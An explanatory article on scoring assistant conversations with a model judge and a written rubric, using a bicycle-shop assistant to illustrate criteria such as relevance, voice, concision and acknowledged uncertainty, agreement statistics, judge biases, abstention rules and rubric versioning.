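# Scoring conversation quality with a model judge and a written rubric: relevance, voice, concision and acknowledged uncertainty

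## What is rubric-based model judging?

In rubric-based model judging, a language model, called the model judge, reads a conversation with an assistant and scores it against a written list of criteria, such as whether the reply answered the question and whether it rambled. Developers use the scores to compare versions of an assistant, to monitor one already in service, and sometimes to train one.

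Rubric-based judging exists because conversation has no single correct reply to score against. Suppose a bicycle shop wants its online assistant to sound friendly and plain. A customer asks, "Will the 700x32 tyre fit my rim, and can I have it by Thursday?" The assistant answers, "Yes, that tyre fits your rim. The courier hasn't confirmed Thursday yet." If the shop stored that answer as the correct one and scored other replies by the words they share with it, "That size is fine, but no word on Thursday from the delivery firm" would score very low, because it shares only three words with the stored answer, no two of them in a row. "Yes, that tyre fits your rim. The courier has confirmed Thursday" would score very high, with ten of its eleven words in common, even though it would mislead the customer.

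*How NOT To Evaluate Your Dialogue System* (2016) gives an example of a reasonable reply to "Why don't we go see a movie?" that would score zero on BLEU, then a standard measure of word overlap. Such measures came from machine translation. They transfer badly to conversation, and *A Review of Evaluation Techniques for Social Dialogue Systems* (2017) offers a likely reason: a remark can have many valid responses that share few or no word sequences.

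People were the first to rate conversations, and automatic methods are still designed to reproduce their ratings. Human evaluation is slow, expensive and sometimes inconsistent, as Elizabeth, Kasicka and colleagues note in *Neural Models and Language Model Prompting for the Multidimensional Evaluation* (2025). Dialogue researchers looking for a cheaper method borrowed BLEU, which counts how many of a reply's short word sequences also occur in a human-written reference, and ROUGE, a similar metric from text summarisation. Neither reliably matched human judgement. A 2016 study found a small positive correlation on Twitter chitchat and none on technical support conversations, and *Achieving Reliable Human Assessment of Open-Domain Dialogue Systems* (2022) reported a strongly negative correlation, at −0.88 for the four-word version of BLEU. *Towards an Automatic Turing Test* (2017) introduced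 ADEM, an evaluator that learned to predict human scores, and in 2020 a metric called FED scored responses in context without a reference reply. From 2023, researchers began prompting general-purpose language models for a grade. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) reported high agreement between GPT-4 and human experts, and Rao and Callison-Burch, in *Autorubric* (2026), call model judging the default approach for evaluating text at scale.

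### Rubrics, criteria and anchors

Rao and Callison-Burch take their vocabulary from educational testing. A rubric is a scoring instrument made up of criteria, which each name one quality to look for, and descriptions of performance at each level. These descriptions are called anchors because they fix what each score means. Researchers use the term "rubric" loosely. In *RUBICON*, Biyani, Bajpai and colleagues (2024) use it for a single assertion, such as "the user explicitly thanks the assistant", which Rao and Callison-Burch would call a criterion.

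Anchors vary in how precisely they define each score. A dialogue-grading prompt in *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) describes all five levels of its scale. A 4 means that the reply meets the requirement with minor omissions or imprecisions, a 3 means that it misses key elements, and a reply that falls between two levels gets the lower one. The 0-to-10 prompt in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) is less specific. It defines 0 as no match, 10 as full satisfaction, and everything from 1 to 9 as "partial satisfaction", so the judge has to decide how a 6 differs from a 7.

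A holistic rubric yields one overall score. An analytic rubric yields a separate score for each criterion, which a formula can then combine. A judge can read a checklist and still score holistically. In WildBench, a benchmark that *Prosa* (2026) uses as its contrast, the judge reads a checklist for guidance but returns a single number from 1 to 10. The *Prosa* judge returns a yes or no for every item, and the score is calculated from those verdicts. If the bicycle assistant got a holistic 7, nobody could tell whether it lost points over Thursday or over its tone. Rao and Callison-Burch prefer analytic rubrics partly for that reason, and also because separate scoring reduces the halo effect, in which a good impression on one quality raises the marks for the rest, and lets developers find out which criteria the judge scores unreliably. However, an analytic rubric doesn't penalize a fault that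 none of its criteria name.

Criteria also differ in the answers they allow. A binary criterion is either met or unmet, a graded (or ordinal) one has ordered levels, and a nominal one has labels without an order. Binary criteria leave the judge the least to decide, but they don't allow partial credit for a reply that answers one of two questions. Longer scales do, but judges tend to cluster their scores at one level, such as 3 out of 5. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) uses three levels for most of the criteria on its dialogue datasets, which seems a sensible compromise.

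A judge can score one reply by itself or compare two and pick the better. In the GPT-4 study, scoring single answers sometimes did slightly worse than comparison and produced more ties, but it scales better because each new reply needs only one judgement instead of one for each rival. Comparison also doesn't show whether either reply is any good, and the bicycle shop has only one reply to assess.

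Developers check a judge's scores against human reference labels, which are ratings people gave to the same replies. These labels have their own faults. Elizabeth and colleagues used a competition dataset of 185 dialogues. Each dialogue had one annotator, only 54 had ratings on all ten dimensions, and relevance was scored from 0 to 100 in the training data but from 1 to 10 in the test data. Some reference labels don't come from people. Rao and Callison-Burch generated both the 100 conversations in their chatbot benchmark and the labels synthetically to control the spread of quality, so matching those labels doesn't show that a judge's scores match human ratings.

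### Four criteria for the bicycle shop

Four qualities matter for the shop's assistant:

- **Relevance** is whether the reply addresses what the customer asked, all of it, and stays on the subject.
- **Voice consistency** is whether the reply keeps to the written manner that the shop chose for its assistant.
- **Concision** is whether the reply conveys its content without words that add nothing.
- **Acknowledged uncertainty** is whether the reply makes plain what the assistant does not know, without casting doubt on what it does know.

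A rubric for them could look like this.

| Criterion | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | Addresses neither the fit nor the delivery date | Addresses only one of them, or addresses both and then drifts to another subject | Addresses both and stays on the subject |
| Voice consistency | Stiff, technical or pushy throughout ("Dimensional compatibility is confirmed") | Mostly friendly and plain, with a lapse into jargon or officialese | Friendly and plain from start to finish |
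| Concision | Most of the reply could go without loss | A sentence or so could go without loss | Nothing could go without losing information or ordinary courtesy |
| Acknowledged uncertainty | Promises Thursday, or gives no sign that the date is open | Hedges without identifying what is unknown ("Delivery times may vary") | States that Thursday is unconfirmed, and states the fit without needless doubt |

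The assistant's reply earns 1 for relevance, concision and acknowledged uncertainty. For acknowledged uncertainty, the judge can cite "hasn't confirmed Thursday yet" as an evidence span, the exact words that justify the score. Voice is harder to score because the reply is plain but may not be friendly. One rater might give 1 and another 0.5, and the anchors do not make clear which score is right. If the shop wanted to know whether the voice stayed consistent over a long conversation, a judge with only these two sentences should abstain, which means reporting that it cannot assess the criterion from the material given.

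None of the four criteria measures whether the tyre fits. A brief, friendly reply that gives the wrong size could score 1 on all four. For the judge to check the fit, the shop has to supply its size chart and add a fifth criterion.

### How the criteria relate to Grice's maxims

The usual theoretical basis for criteria like these is the philosopher Paul Grice's essay *Logic and Conversation* (1975). Grice argued that conversation is normally a cooperative effort, and that speakers are expected to contribute what its purpose requires at each stage. He called this the Cooperative Principle and grouped four sets of maxims under it. Speakers should give as much information as the exchange needs and no more (Quantity), and should not say what they believe is false or lack adequate evidence for (Quality). They should also be relevant (Relation) and express themselves clearly, briefly and in an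 orderly way (Manner).

Relevance corresponds to Grice's maxim of Relation, the closest match of the four, though Grice admitted that the maxim's short wording hides difficult problems, such as how to allow for legitimate changes of subject. These problems remain. In *Not What, But How* (Pawar, Masud and colleagues, 2026), a model judge labelled replies to Reddit questions for each maxim, and the two human checkers accepted its labels for Relation less often than those for the other three. The shop's criterion also covers a fault that Grice placed under Quantity. A reply that ignores the delivery question is on topic but gives too little information.

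Concision falls under two of Grice's maxims. "Be brief" belongs to Manner, while the rule against giving more information than necessary belongs to Quantity. In *Language Models in Dialogue*, Miehling, Nagireddy and colleagues (2024) write that Quantity concerns which units of information a reply contains and Manner how efficiently it conveys them. Saying twice that the tyre fits is a fault of Manner, and adding an unrequested paragraph on tyre pressure is a fault of Quantity. Grice doubted that the rule against giving too much information was needed, since the maxim of relevance would have the same effect. In a rubric, this overlap means that the paragraph on tyre pressure can lose marks under both relevance and concision.

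Voice consistency fits Grice's maxims worst. Manner is the closest category because it concerns how something is said, but a reply can be clear, brief and orderly and still sound bureaucratic. Grice put "Be polite" outside his scheme, among the aesthetic, social and moral maxims, and he never says in the essay that a speaker should sound the same from one remark to the next.

Acknowledged uncertainty extends Quality. An assistant with no news from the courier could satisfy Quality by not mentioning Thursday. Grice gives a similar example, in which someone planning a holiday asks where a friend lives and is told "Somewhere in the South of France". The answer is less specific than the questioner needs because the speaker has no evidence for anything more exact, and the listener infers that the speaker does not know the town. Under the shop's criterion, the assistant should state such a gap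 outright instead of leaving it to inference. Miehling and colleagues evidently found Grice's four maxims insufficient here, since they added a maxim of transparency, which requires a reply to make clear the limits of the speaker's knowledge.

A rubric also differs from Grice's account in a deeper way, because it treats every departure from a maxim as a lost point. Grice was mostly interested in what happens when speakers break the maxims openly and listeners work out why. For example, a tutor who writes only that a philosophy candidate has excellent English and regular attendance implies that the candidate is weak at philosophy. Deducting points for every departure is reasonable for a shop assistant but would be absurd for a novelist. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists further problems for theories built on such principles, including clashes between maxims, a lack of determinacy,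 and the fact that speakers often have other goals, as when a shop assistant also wants to sell tyres.

The maxims may still be useful as a prompt for writing criteria. Biyani and colleagues had GPT-4 generate criteria for conversations with a debugging assistant. When they removed the instructions based on conversational principles, including Grice's maxims, accuracy at telling good conversations from bad fell from 76% to 64%. The test set had about 50 conversations, so the drop represents about six conversations.

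### Measuring agreement

Suppose a person and a model judge, Judge A, each score the same ten replies for concision. The person gives three 0s, four 0.5s and three 1s. Judge A gives two 0s, five 0.5s and three 1s, and matches the person on seven replies. Two raters who scattered those same marks at random would also match now and then: on 0 with probability 0.3 × 0.2, on 0.5 with probability 0.4 × 0.5, and on 1 with probability 0.3 × 0.3, which adds up to 0.35. Cohen's kappa subtracts this chance agreement:

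κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e) = (0.70 − 0.35) / (1 − 0.35) = 0.54

Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for chance-level agreement, and negative for agreement below chance.

Plain kappa penalizes a 0 against a 0.5 as heavily as a 0 against a 1. Li, Gao and Yu (2023), in *Kappa statistic considerations in evaluating inter-rater reliability between two raters*, recommend a weighted version for ordered scales with three or more levels. In the quadratic form, the penalty is the square of the distance between the two scores, measured as a share of the whole scale. On the shop's scale, the penalty is 0.25 for a miss by one level and 1 for a miss by two. All three of Judge A's misses are by one level. The average penalty per reply is 0.075, the average expected by chance is 0.275, and quadratic-weighted kappa is 1 − 0.075/0.275,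 or 0.73.

Judge B gives each mark as often as Judge A does and also matches the person seven times. One of its three misses is off by a single level, but the other two give a 0 in place of a 1 or the reverse. Plain kappa stays at 0.54, while the average penalty rises to 0.225 and weighted kappa drops to 0.18.

Rank correlation, usually Spearman's, measures only how closely two raters agree on the order of the replies, regardless of the scores they give. Judge C scores every reply exactly one level too high. On a different batch of ten, the person gives five replies a 0 and five a 0.5, and Judge C gives them 0.5 and 1 respectively. The rank correlation is perfect, even though the two never give a reply the same score.

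| | Exact agreement | Kappa | Quadratic-weighted kappa | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A (near misses) | 70% | 0.54 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Judge B (two reversals) | 70% | 0.54 | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| Judge C (one level too generous) | 0% | −0.33 | 0.33 | 1.00 |

Which column matters depends on the use. Judge C would be good at choosing the better of two versions of the assistant, but it would miss every reply that scores 0 on acknowledged uncertainty. The competition that Elizabeth and colleagues entered ranked judges by the average absolute value of the rank correlation. This measure allows for scales that change between datasets, but it also gives full credit to a judge that ranks everything backwards. The authors also tracked positive correlation.

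A kappa value is therefore hard to interpret if the paper doesn't say how it was weighted. When Li and colleagues recalculated one radiologist's agreement with a reference standard on tumour response, the same ratings gave a kappa of 0.57 unweighted and 0.75 with quadratic weights. Kappa can also be low despite high agreement when most ratings fall in one category. If two raters each pass 95 of 100 replies as relevant and fail five different ones, they agree on 90, but 90.5 agreements are expected by chance, so kappa is −0.05. For this reason, Pawar and colleagues reported how often people accepted the judge's labels instead of kappa. *A comprehensive guide to study the agreement and reliability* recommends reporting plain agreement and the distribution of the ratings alongside the chance-corrected figure.

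Raw agreement is easy to confuse with kappa, which corrects for agreement expected by chance. In the *RUBICON* study, two engineers agreed on 17 of 20 conversations. The paper describes this 0.85 agreement as "almost perfect", a label from a common scale for kappa, but 0.85 is the raw proportion. If good and bad conversations were about equally common, kappa would be near 0.70, which is "substantial" on the same scale.

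## How does a written criterion become a score?

In a scoring run, the model judge answers one question per criterion with a label, and the score is calculated from the labels. Suppose another customer asks the bicycle shop about the same tyre and a Thursday delivery, and the shop wants to score the assistant's reply: "Good news! The 700x32 is dimensionally compatible with your rim, and it will arrive on Thursday. So you'll have it by Thursday." The steps below mostly follow Autorubric, Rao and Callison-Burch's open-source software for rubric judging.

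### Choosing criteria and writing anchors

Rao and Callison-Burch borrow three rules from educational testing. A criterion should measure one quality, because a low mark for "accurate and well-written" could mean inaccuracy or poor writing. It should measure the quality the developer cares about, not a convenient stand-in such as length or formality. Its anchors should describe things a reader can observe. "Cites at least three peer-reviewed sources" is a usable anchor, while "demonstrates excellent research" leaves "excellent" undefined. The rubric's author has to apply these rules because the software can't enforce them.

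The shop's rubric doesn't strictly follow the one-quality rule. A relevance score of 0.5 can mean that the reply skipped one of the two questions, or that it answered both and then went off topic. This is acceptable if the shop also reads the judge's reasons, since it can't tell from the score alone which fault to fix.

Anchors also have to fit every conversation they will score. The shop wrote its anchors for acknowledged uncertainty on a day when the courier hadn't confirmed, so a reply that promises Thursday scores 0, which would be unfair on a day when the courier has confirmed. A reusable version could give 0 for stating something as fact when the shop's records leave it open, 0.5 for hedging without saying what is unknown, and 1 for saying what is unknown and stating the rest plainly.

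### Deciding what the judge sees

The reworded anchors work only if the judge has the shop's records. To score relevance, it needs the customer's question as well as the reply. To score voice, it needs a description of the voice the shop wants. To score acknowledged uncertainty, it needs the courier's status, because "it will arrive on Thursday" is justified only if the courier has confirmed the date. If the shop sends only the question and the reply, the judge can't tell whether the courier has confirmed it.

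Too much context can also do harm. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) examines judges that score successive revisions of a text from 0 to 5. In the experiment, some prompts included a score from an earlier round. This score was chosen at random from those below the pass mark, so it carried no information about the text. The paper concludes that such leftover scores compromise the independence of the new judgement. A team that rescores replies after each change to its assistant should therefore keep the old scores out of the prompt.

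### Asking about each criterion separately

Autorubric sends a separate request for each criterion to limit the halo effect. With four criteria and one judge, scoring the shop's reply takes four requests, each containing one criterion, its answer options and the same conversation. A language model that writes all four scores in one output is especially prone to the halo effect, because the earlier scores are in its context when it generates the later ones.

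In *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators*, Stureborg, Alikaniotis and Suhara (2024) had GPT-4 score news summaries for coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance in a single output. Its scores barely distinguished coherence from consistency, correlating at 0.979, compared with 0.315 for human scores. Order also affected how well GPT-3.5's coherence scores matched those of experts, with a rank correlation of 0.400 when coherence came first in the output and 0.368 when it came last.

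Scoring each criterion in a separate request stops one score from influencing the next, but it can't remove the halo effect entirely, because each request still includes the whole reply. A charming reply may get a generous mark for concision even if its mark for voice isn't in the request. Autorubric's prompt includes an instruction not to let overall quality influence the verdict, which may or may not help.

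It isn't clear that model judges show a stronger halo effect than people do. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), an audit of twelve judges on student essays, estimated how far each judge's scores for different traits moved together beyond what the essays themselves explained. The estimates ranged from 0.15 to 0.49. Eight judges fell below the benchmark of 0.26 set by the more halo-prone human rater, and four were above it. Under another calibration, the human raters' values rose to between 0.36 and 0.59, and no judge exceeded the more halo-prone rater on either essay set. The paper concludes that halo figures from studies with different calibrations can't be compared, and it applies this to its own planned comparison.

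More recent evidence weakens the argument that separate requests are more accurate. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* tested three inexpensive 2026 judges on nine collections of human-rated texts, using both separate requests and the whole rubric at once. Of the 27 comparisons, using the whole rubric at once was clearly better in two, by about 6 points each, and clearly worse in two, by about 5. The two methods were within 5 points of each other in sixteen, and the other seven results were too uncertain to classify. None of the four clear differences was on a dialogue dataset.

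Scoring each criterion in a separate request is fairly cheap. In that study, it took nearly five times as many requests as joint scoring but cost only 1.2 to 1.8 times as much, because most of the cost came from the judges' reasoning and writing, which they do for every criterion either way.

Switching between the two methods still changed 12% to 24% of individual verdicts, depending on the judge, while repeating identical whole-rubric requests on a sample changed only 7% to 14%. A developer can defend either method but shouldn't switch halfway through comparing two versions of an assistant. For the shop, separate requests look like a low-cost precaution, particularly as it wants to know which of the four qualities is getting worse.

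### Shuffling the answer options

Each request lists the possible answers, which for the shop are the three anchors, so the judge is answering a multiple-choice question. Some language models tend to choose answers in certain positions. Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026), in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, tested six judges on five-level rubrics. They rotated the options so that every score appeared equally often in every position, so a judge unaffected by position would choose each position 20% of the time. On news summaries, Gemma-3-27B chose the last position 31% of the time and the first 12%. GPT-OSS-20B chose the first position 28% of the time and the last 17%, while the larger GPT-OSS-120B showed almost no position bias.

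If the options stay in a fixed order, such a preference always favours the same score. If the shop lists its anchors from 0 to 1, a judge that leans towards the last option will score replies too high. Autorubric therefore shuffles the options for each evaluation, using a stored seed so that the shuffle can be repeated.

Shuffling the options once turns a judge's constant bias into random error, which averages out over many replies but can still make any single score wrong. Asking the same question several times with the options in different orders and averaging the answers reduces that error. Xu and colleagues found that three orders gave about two thirds of the achievable improvement and five gave about 85%. Averaging improved agreement with human ratings mainly for judges that started with a strong bias. Even so, the order of the options changed the top-ranked reply on 15% to 41% of prompts.

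They also found that the order of the criteria shifts scores when a judge rates several in one prompt, which is another reason to rate each one separately. Their results give some support to the shop's three-level scale, since five of the six judges showed their weakest position preference on scales of three or five levels, rather than two or nine.

Longer scales are not always worse. When Stureborg and colleagues had GPT-4 rate summaries from 1 to 10, its average rank correlation with experts was 0.428, compared with 0.339 on a scale of 1 to 5 and 0.383 on a scale of 1 to 100. On the 100-point scale, the models mostly gave scores of 60 or higher and favored round numbers such as 90 and 95. The prompts described only the ends of each scale, in general terms ("very poor", "very good"), so the results don't show how well a ten-level scale would work with a proper anchor for each level.

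### Requiring a reason and an evidence span

Autorubric requires a short explanation with every verdict and tells the judge to cite specific text from the reply. For voice, the judge might choose 0.5 and cite "dimensionally compatible" as jargon. For concision, it might choose 0.5 and cite "So you'll have it by Thursday", which repeats the previous sentence.

The evidence span is the more useful of the two because the shop can check it. A simple program can confirm that the quoted words occur in the reply, and a person can quickly see whether they support the score. Spans work less well for omissions. If a reply never mentions delivery, the judge has nothing to quote in support of a low relevance score and can only describe what is missing.

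A judge's plausible explanation is limited evidence that it scored properly. Rao and Callison-Burch warn that such explanations are rationalisations after the fact and don't replace human review. Their reply format puts the verdict before the explanation, so unless the judge reasoned privately first, the explanation can't have influenced the verdict.

### Allowing abstention

On acknowledged uncertainty, the judge should abstain, a verdict Autorubric calls "cannot assess". The reply promises Thursday, but nothing in the judge's material shows whether the courier has confirmed. Without the option to abstain, the judge would have to guess, and the shop couldn't tell the guess from a real finding.

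The judge needs instructions on when to abstain. Autorubric's prompt allows abstention only in cases such as missing attachments or garbled text, and not when the judge can make a reasonable inference or when the reply falls short. This discourages unnecessary abstentions, but it might lead a judge to infer that the assistant must have checked with the courier. The shop would do better to state explicitly that a missing delivery record is grounds for abstaining.

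Judges also abstain on the wrong conversations. In Rao and Callison-Burch's benchmark of 100 chatbot conversations, the criterion for specificity allowed "not applicable". The judge chose it for 16 conversations, but only six of those had the same reference label. The judge also missed three conversations that the reference labels marked "not applicable".

### Converting labels to numbers and combining them

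Autorubric attaches a fixed number to each option, so shuffling the options doesn't change their numbers. A binary criterion counts 1 if met and 0 if unmet. For graded criteria, the rubric's author picks the numbers. Giving the shop's middle anchor 0.5 assumes that the step from bad to middling is worth as much as the step from middling to good. Unordered labels can share a number. For example, the chatbot benchmark gives 0 both to replies that are too brief and to replies that are too verbose, so its total can't show which fault occurred.

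The author also gives each criterion a weight. Suppose the shop's weights and the judge's verdicts are these:

| Criterion | Weight | Verdict | Weight × verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Voice consistency | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Concision | 2 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Acknowledged uncertainty | 2 | Abstained | – |

For a rubric with at least one positive weight, Autorubric's formula is

score = (v₁w₁ + v₂w₂ + … + vₙwₙ) / W₊

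where v is the value of each verdict, w is the criterion's weight and W₊ is the sum of the positive weights. The software raises any negative result to 0 and lowers any result above 1 to 1.

The three scored criteria contribute 4.5 points, and Autorubric offers four rules for handling the abstention. SKIP, the default, leaves the criterion out of both the sum and W₊, so the score is 4.5/6, or 0.75. ZERO keeps the criterion's weight in W₊ but gives no credit, so the score is 4.5/8, or 0.56. PARTIAL gives a set share of the credit; with half credit, the score is 5.5/8, or 0.69. FAIL treats the criterion as failed, which gives the same score as ZERO when the weight is positive.

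If the shop requires 0.7 for a pass, the same reply passes under SKIP and fails under the other three rules, even though the judge's verdicts are identical. With the delivery record in the prompt, the shop would probably have got a different score from any of these. If the courier had confirmed, the reply would earn full marks for acknowledged uncertainty and score 6.5/8, or 0.81. If the date was still open, it would earn 0 for that criterion and score 0.56. SKIP gives a score between these two because leaving out a criterion is equivalent to assuming that the reply would have done as well on it as on the rest.

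The fair rule depends on who caused the gap. The UK AI Security Institute's *Scoring Policy*, the documentation for its evaluation software Inspect, takes this approach to whole test items. If the tested model returns an empty or unusable answer, the item counts as 0 and stays in the denominator. If the grading model returns a verdict that the software can't read, the item drops out. By that reasoning, SKIP suits the shop's case because the shop forgot the record, and the assistant shouldn't lose points for that. ZERO would suit a reply too garbled to assess.

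Inspect also records how many items it scored and how many it left unscored. The shop could do the same and report "0.75, from criteria worth 6 of 8 points". This matters most when the judge skips many criteria. If the judge skips every criterion, Autorubric's formula gives the reply a total of 0, the same as a reply that fails every criterion.

A total can hide serious faults as well as abstentions. A reply that answered only one of the customer's two questions, but in a perfect voice and with no wasted words, would also earn 4.5 of the 6 points, or 0.75, although its fault is more serious. With equal weights, the original verdicts would give 0.67 instead of 0.75. The shop should therefore keep the separate verdicts next to the total, and freeze the weights and the abstention rule as part of the rubric version.

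Negative weights work as penalties. Suppose the shop adds the criterion "pushes a product that the customer did not ask about", with a weight of −2. Here, "met" means that the fault is present. If the original reply had also pushed a helmet, its sum would fall from 4.5 to 2.5, and its score under SKIP would fall from 0.75 to 0.42. The penalty doesn't enter W₊, so avoiding the fault earns no credit. Because scores are cut off at 0, a reply whose penalties slightly exceed its credit gets the same score as one with no credit.

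When a rubric contains only penalties, Autorubric starts from 1 and subtracts the share of the total penalty weight that the reply incurs. With penalties of −1 and −3, a reply that incurs only the −1 penalty scores 1 − 1/4, or 0.75.

### Adding examples and more judges

Developers often also put a few already scored replies into the prompt, which is called few-shot prompting. These examples show the judge where the developer draws the line between 0.5 and 1, which a short anchor may not make clear. Autorubric takes its examples from a separate set of labelled replies and balances their verdicts so that they don't bias the judge toward passing replies.

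Rao and Callison-Burch tested this on answers to university chemistry questions. Across 819 decisions, five examples raised the judge's agreement with human graders from 78.0% to 80.7%. With the examples, 54 decisions improved and 32 got worse, a net gain of 22. Adding more examples did little. In a separate run, accuracy was 80.0% with five examples and 80.8% with twenty.

Examples can also change the scores of unrelated replies. *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) began with a case in which adding one example of a 4-point reply to a judge for a financial advice assistant had this effect. For the shop, a sample reply about tyres might alter how strictly the judge scores a reply about brakes. Comparing the scores with human reference labels before and after adding the examples would show whether this happens.

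The other measure is to ask several judges and combine their verdicts, usually by majority vote or averaging. If three judges are each right 80% of the time, the majority is right about 90% of the time when their errors are independent, but still only 80% when they all err on the same replies.

Judges tend to make the same mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* compared language models with Jev, a classifier that returns only probabilities. On the graded criteria, where Jev was most confident in a wrong answer, three language models from different companies gave the same wrong answer in 242 of 252 verdicts, or 96%. If their errors were independent, about half would have matched. Some of this may reflect disputed labels, since most of the errors were on items where the human raters disagreed. Still, taking the median verdict of several judges never clearly improved on the most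 accurate single judge.

### Autorubric's comparison of configurations

Rao and Callison-Burch also tested whether these measures work together. They used 80 of their synthetic chatbot conversations, with six criteria each, and three judges from different model families. The default set-up used shuffling, three examples per criterion and the SKIP rule. They varied it by removing or adding one measure at a time, then by removing several at once. The table shows exact agreement with the reference labels for the default, and the change in percentage points for each variation.

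| Set-up | Gemini-3-Flash | GPT-5.4-nano | LLaMA-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 60.4% | 51.0% | 19.4% |
| Without shuffling | −0.4 | −4.3 | +4.6 |
| Without examples | −0.6 | −2.7 | +2.1 |
| Repeated votes by the same model | +0.9 to +1.1 | −4.1 to −2.0 | +2.1 to +5.4 |
| Without the mitigations | −3.1 | −2.7 | −0.2 |

All three judges did better with the default set-up than without the mitigations, though LLaMA gained only 0.2 points. No single mitigation helped every judge. Shuffling helped GPT-5.4-nano, made almost no difference to Gemini and coincided with worse results for LLaMA. Repeated votes helped Gemini a little and hurt GPT-5.4-nano. The averages also hide opposite effects within one model. Without examples, LLaMA came within one level of the label 20.5 points more often on graded criteria but did 15 points worse on the binary criterion.

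The small differences deserve little weight, because each set-up ran only once and a change of 0.4 points is two decisions out of 480. LLaMA's kappa was about zero in the default set-up, which is chance level, so its gains don't make it usable. The 41-point gap between the best and worst judges matters more, and no mitigation came close to closing it. A majority vote across the three model families reached 57.1%, worse than Gemini alone, presumably because the two weaker judges could outvote it. A team with limited time should choose the judge first and then test each mitigation on that judge.

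### Deriving criteria from labelled conversations

So far the shop has written its criteria by hand. RUBICON, a method published by Biyani and colleagues in 2024, instead derives criteria from conversations that people have already labelled good or bad. The researchers collected 127 conversations over 30 days from an assistant that helps C# programmers debug their code, and kept 100 after excluding those with logging faults. Two of the researchers labelled the conversations by whether the assistant had given the programmer concrete help. They labelled the first 20 together and the next 20 independently, then divided the remaining 60 between them, so most conversations had only one labeller. The team used half of the conversations to derive the criteria and half to test them.

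For each conversation in the first half, GPT-4 wrote three reasons why it was good or bad. It then turned batches of these reasons into a large pool of short assertions and removed duplicates. A selection algorithm picked ten signs of satisfaction and ten of dissatisfaction from the pool, one at a time. It favoured assertions that put the average scores of good and bad conversations far apart and let a single cut-off separate the two groups cleanly.

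To score a new conversation, GPT-4 rated its agreement with each assertion on a five-point scale, taking up to ten assertions per request. The method converted the ratings to a range of 0 to 10, made the dissatisfaction ratings negative, and added them with equal weights. It counted "not applicable" as neutral, another rule that can't be seen in the total. If one assertion is that the assistant failed to open a file the user had linked, a conversation with no linked file would still lose 5 of a possible 10 points.

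Biyani and colleagues compared the derived criteria with a set that an earlier technique had learned from Bing Copilot conversations. An experienced engineer had replaced seven of the criteria in that set with ones about debugging. Both sets classified 76% of the test conversations correctly. The average scores of good and bad conversations differed by 27.4 points with the derived criteria and by 11.3 with the other set. If conversations with middling scores were left unclassified, the derived criteria could classify 84% of conversations at a precision above 0.9, compared with 64% for the other set.

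That is an advantage for a developer who can send the uncertain cases to a person. But the paper's conclusion that its rubrics beat those "manually written by experts" is too strong. Nobody in the study wrote a full set by hand, and the overall accuracy was the same. The published precision and recall also imply that the test half contained 25 good and 25 bad conversations. At the ordinary cut-off, the derived criteria passed 11 of the bad ones and the adapted set passed 9.

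Deriving criteria doesn't remove the need for human judgement either. When the authors took out their instructions about what a debugging assistant is for, accuracy fell to 52%, barely better than chance. The labels also limit what the method can find. If the shop labelled conversations by whether the customer left happy, one with a false promise of Thursday would probably count as a success, because the customer wouldn't discover the problem until then. The method would be unlikely to produce a criterion for acknowledged uncertainty from such labels.

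Derived criteria are better at revealing faults that nobody thought to look for. GPT-4's reasons led the assistant's developers to notice that users had no good way to give it new files, and that some users had mistaken it for a different assistant. The shop could find candidate criteria the same way and still write by hand those that express its own standards, such as never promising a date that the courier hasn't confirmed.

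## What must a rubric version fix, and what happens when it changes?

Once the shop has settled on its criteria, it will want to compare this month's scores with last month's. The comparison works only if nothing but the replies has changed, so a rubric version has to be a frozen copy of everything besides the reply that can change a score. That includes the abstention rule, which affected the tyre reply's score, as well as the wording of the criteria.

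### What to record

| Part | What to record | How a change could move the shop's scores |
|---|---|---|
| Criteria | The full wording of each one | A new criterion for tyre fit lowers replies that give the wrong size |
| Anchors | Each level's description and label, and the order or shuffling seed | A stricter middle anchor for concision lowers replies with one spare sentence |
| Judge prompt | The exact text, including any scored examples | "If in doubt, give the lower score" lowers borderline replies |
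| Judge model and settings | The exact model version, the temperature and the number of repeats | A harsher model lowers most replies |
| Context rule | Which records and earlier messages the judge receives | Without the courier's status, the judge abstains or guesses |
| Weights | The weight of each criterion and the value of each level | Equal weights turn 0.75 into 0.67 |
| Abstention rule | What the formula does with a missing verdict | ZERO instead of SKIP turns 0.75 into 0.56 |
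| Calibration data | The human-rated examples and the adjustment fitted to them | Ratings from a stricter colleague lower every adjusted score |

Some of these matter more for single replies than for averages. One is temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's output is. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, the audit of essay judges, switching the temperature from 0 to 0.7 changed no judge's average by more than 9 points out of 1,000, but it caused 38% to 100% of the variation between repeated scorings of the same essay.

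*When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) adds an easily forgotten part, the way the software reads the judge's output. In one experiment, pairs of judges debated which of two answers was better, and measured accuracy rose by as much as 0.317. But the software counted any unreadable first verdict as a vote for answer A, and the logs didn't show how often that happened, so the paper does not attribute the gain to the debate.

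Even cosmetic edits can change scores. *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* tested this on 320 chatbot replies. Listing the five anchors from 5 to 1 instead of 1 to 5 changed 23% of GPT-4o's scores and 40% of those from a small model, Qwen3-8B. Numbering them with Roman numerals also changed 23% of GPT-4o's scores, and 52% of Qwen3-32B's. The judges ran at temperature 0, so randomness probably explains few of these changes.

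Reversing the anchors changed GPT-4o's scores for nearly one reply in four, but the correlation with reference scores only fell from 0.758 to 0.748. A developer who checked only the correlation would have missed the change. The shop should treat the rubric as a new version even if only its layout has been tidied.

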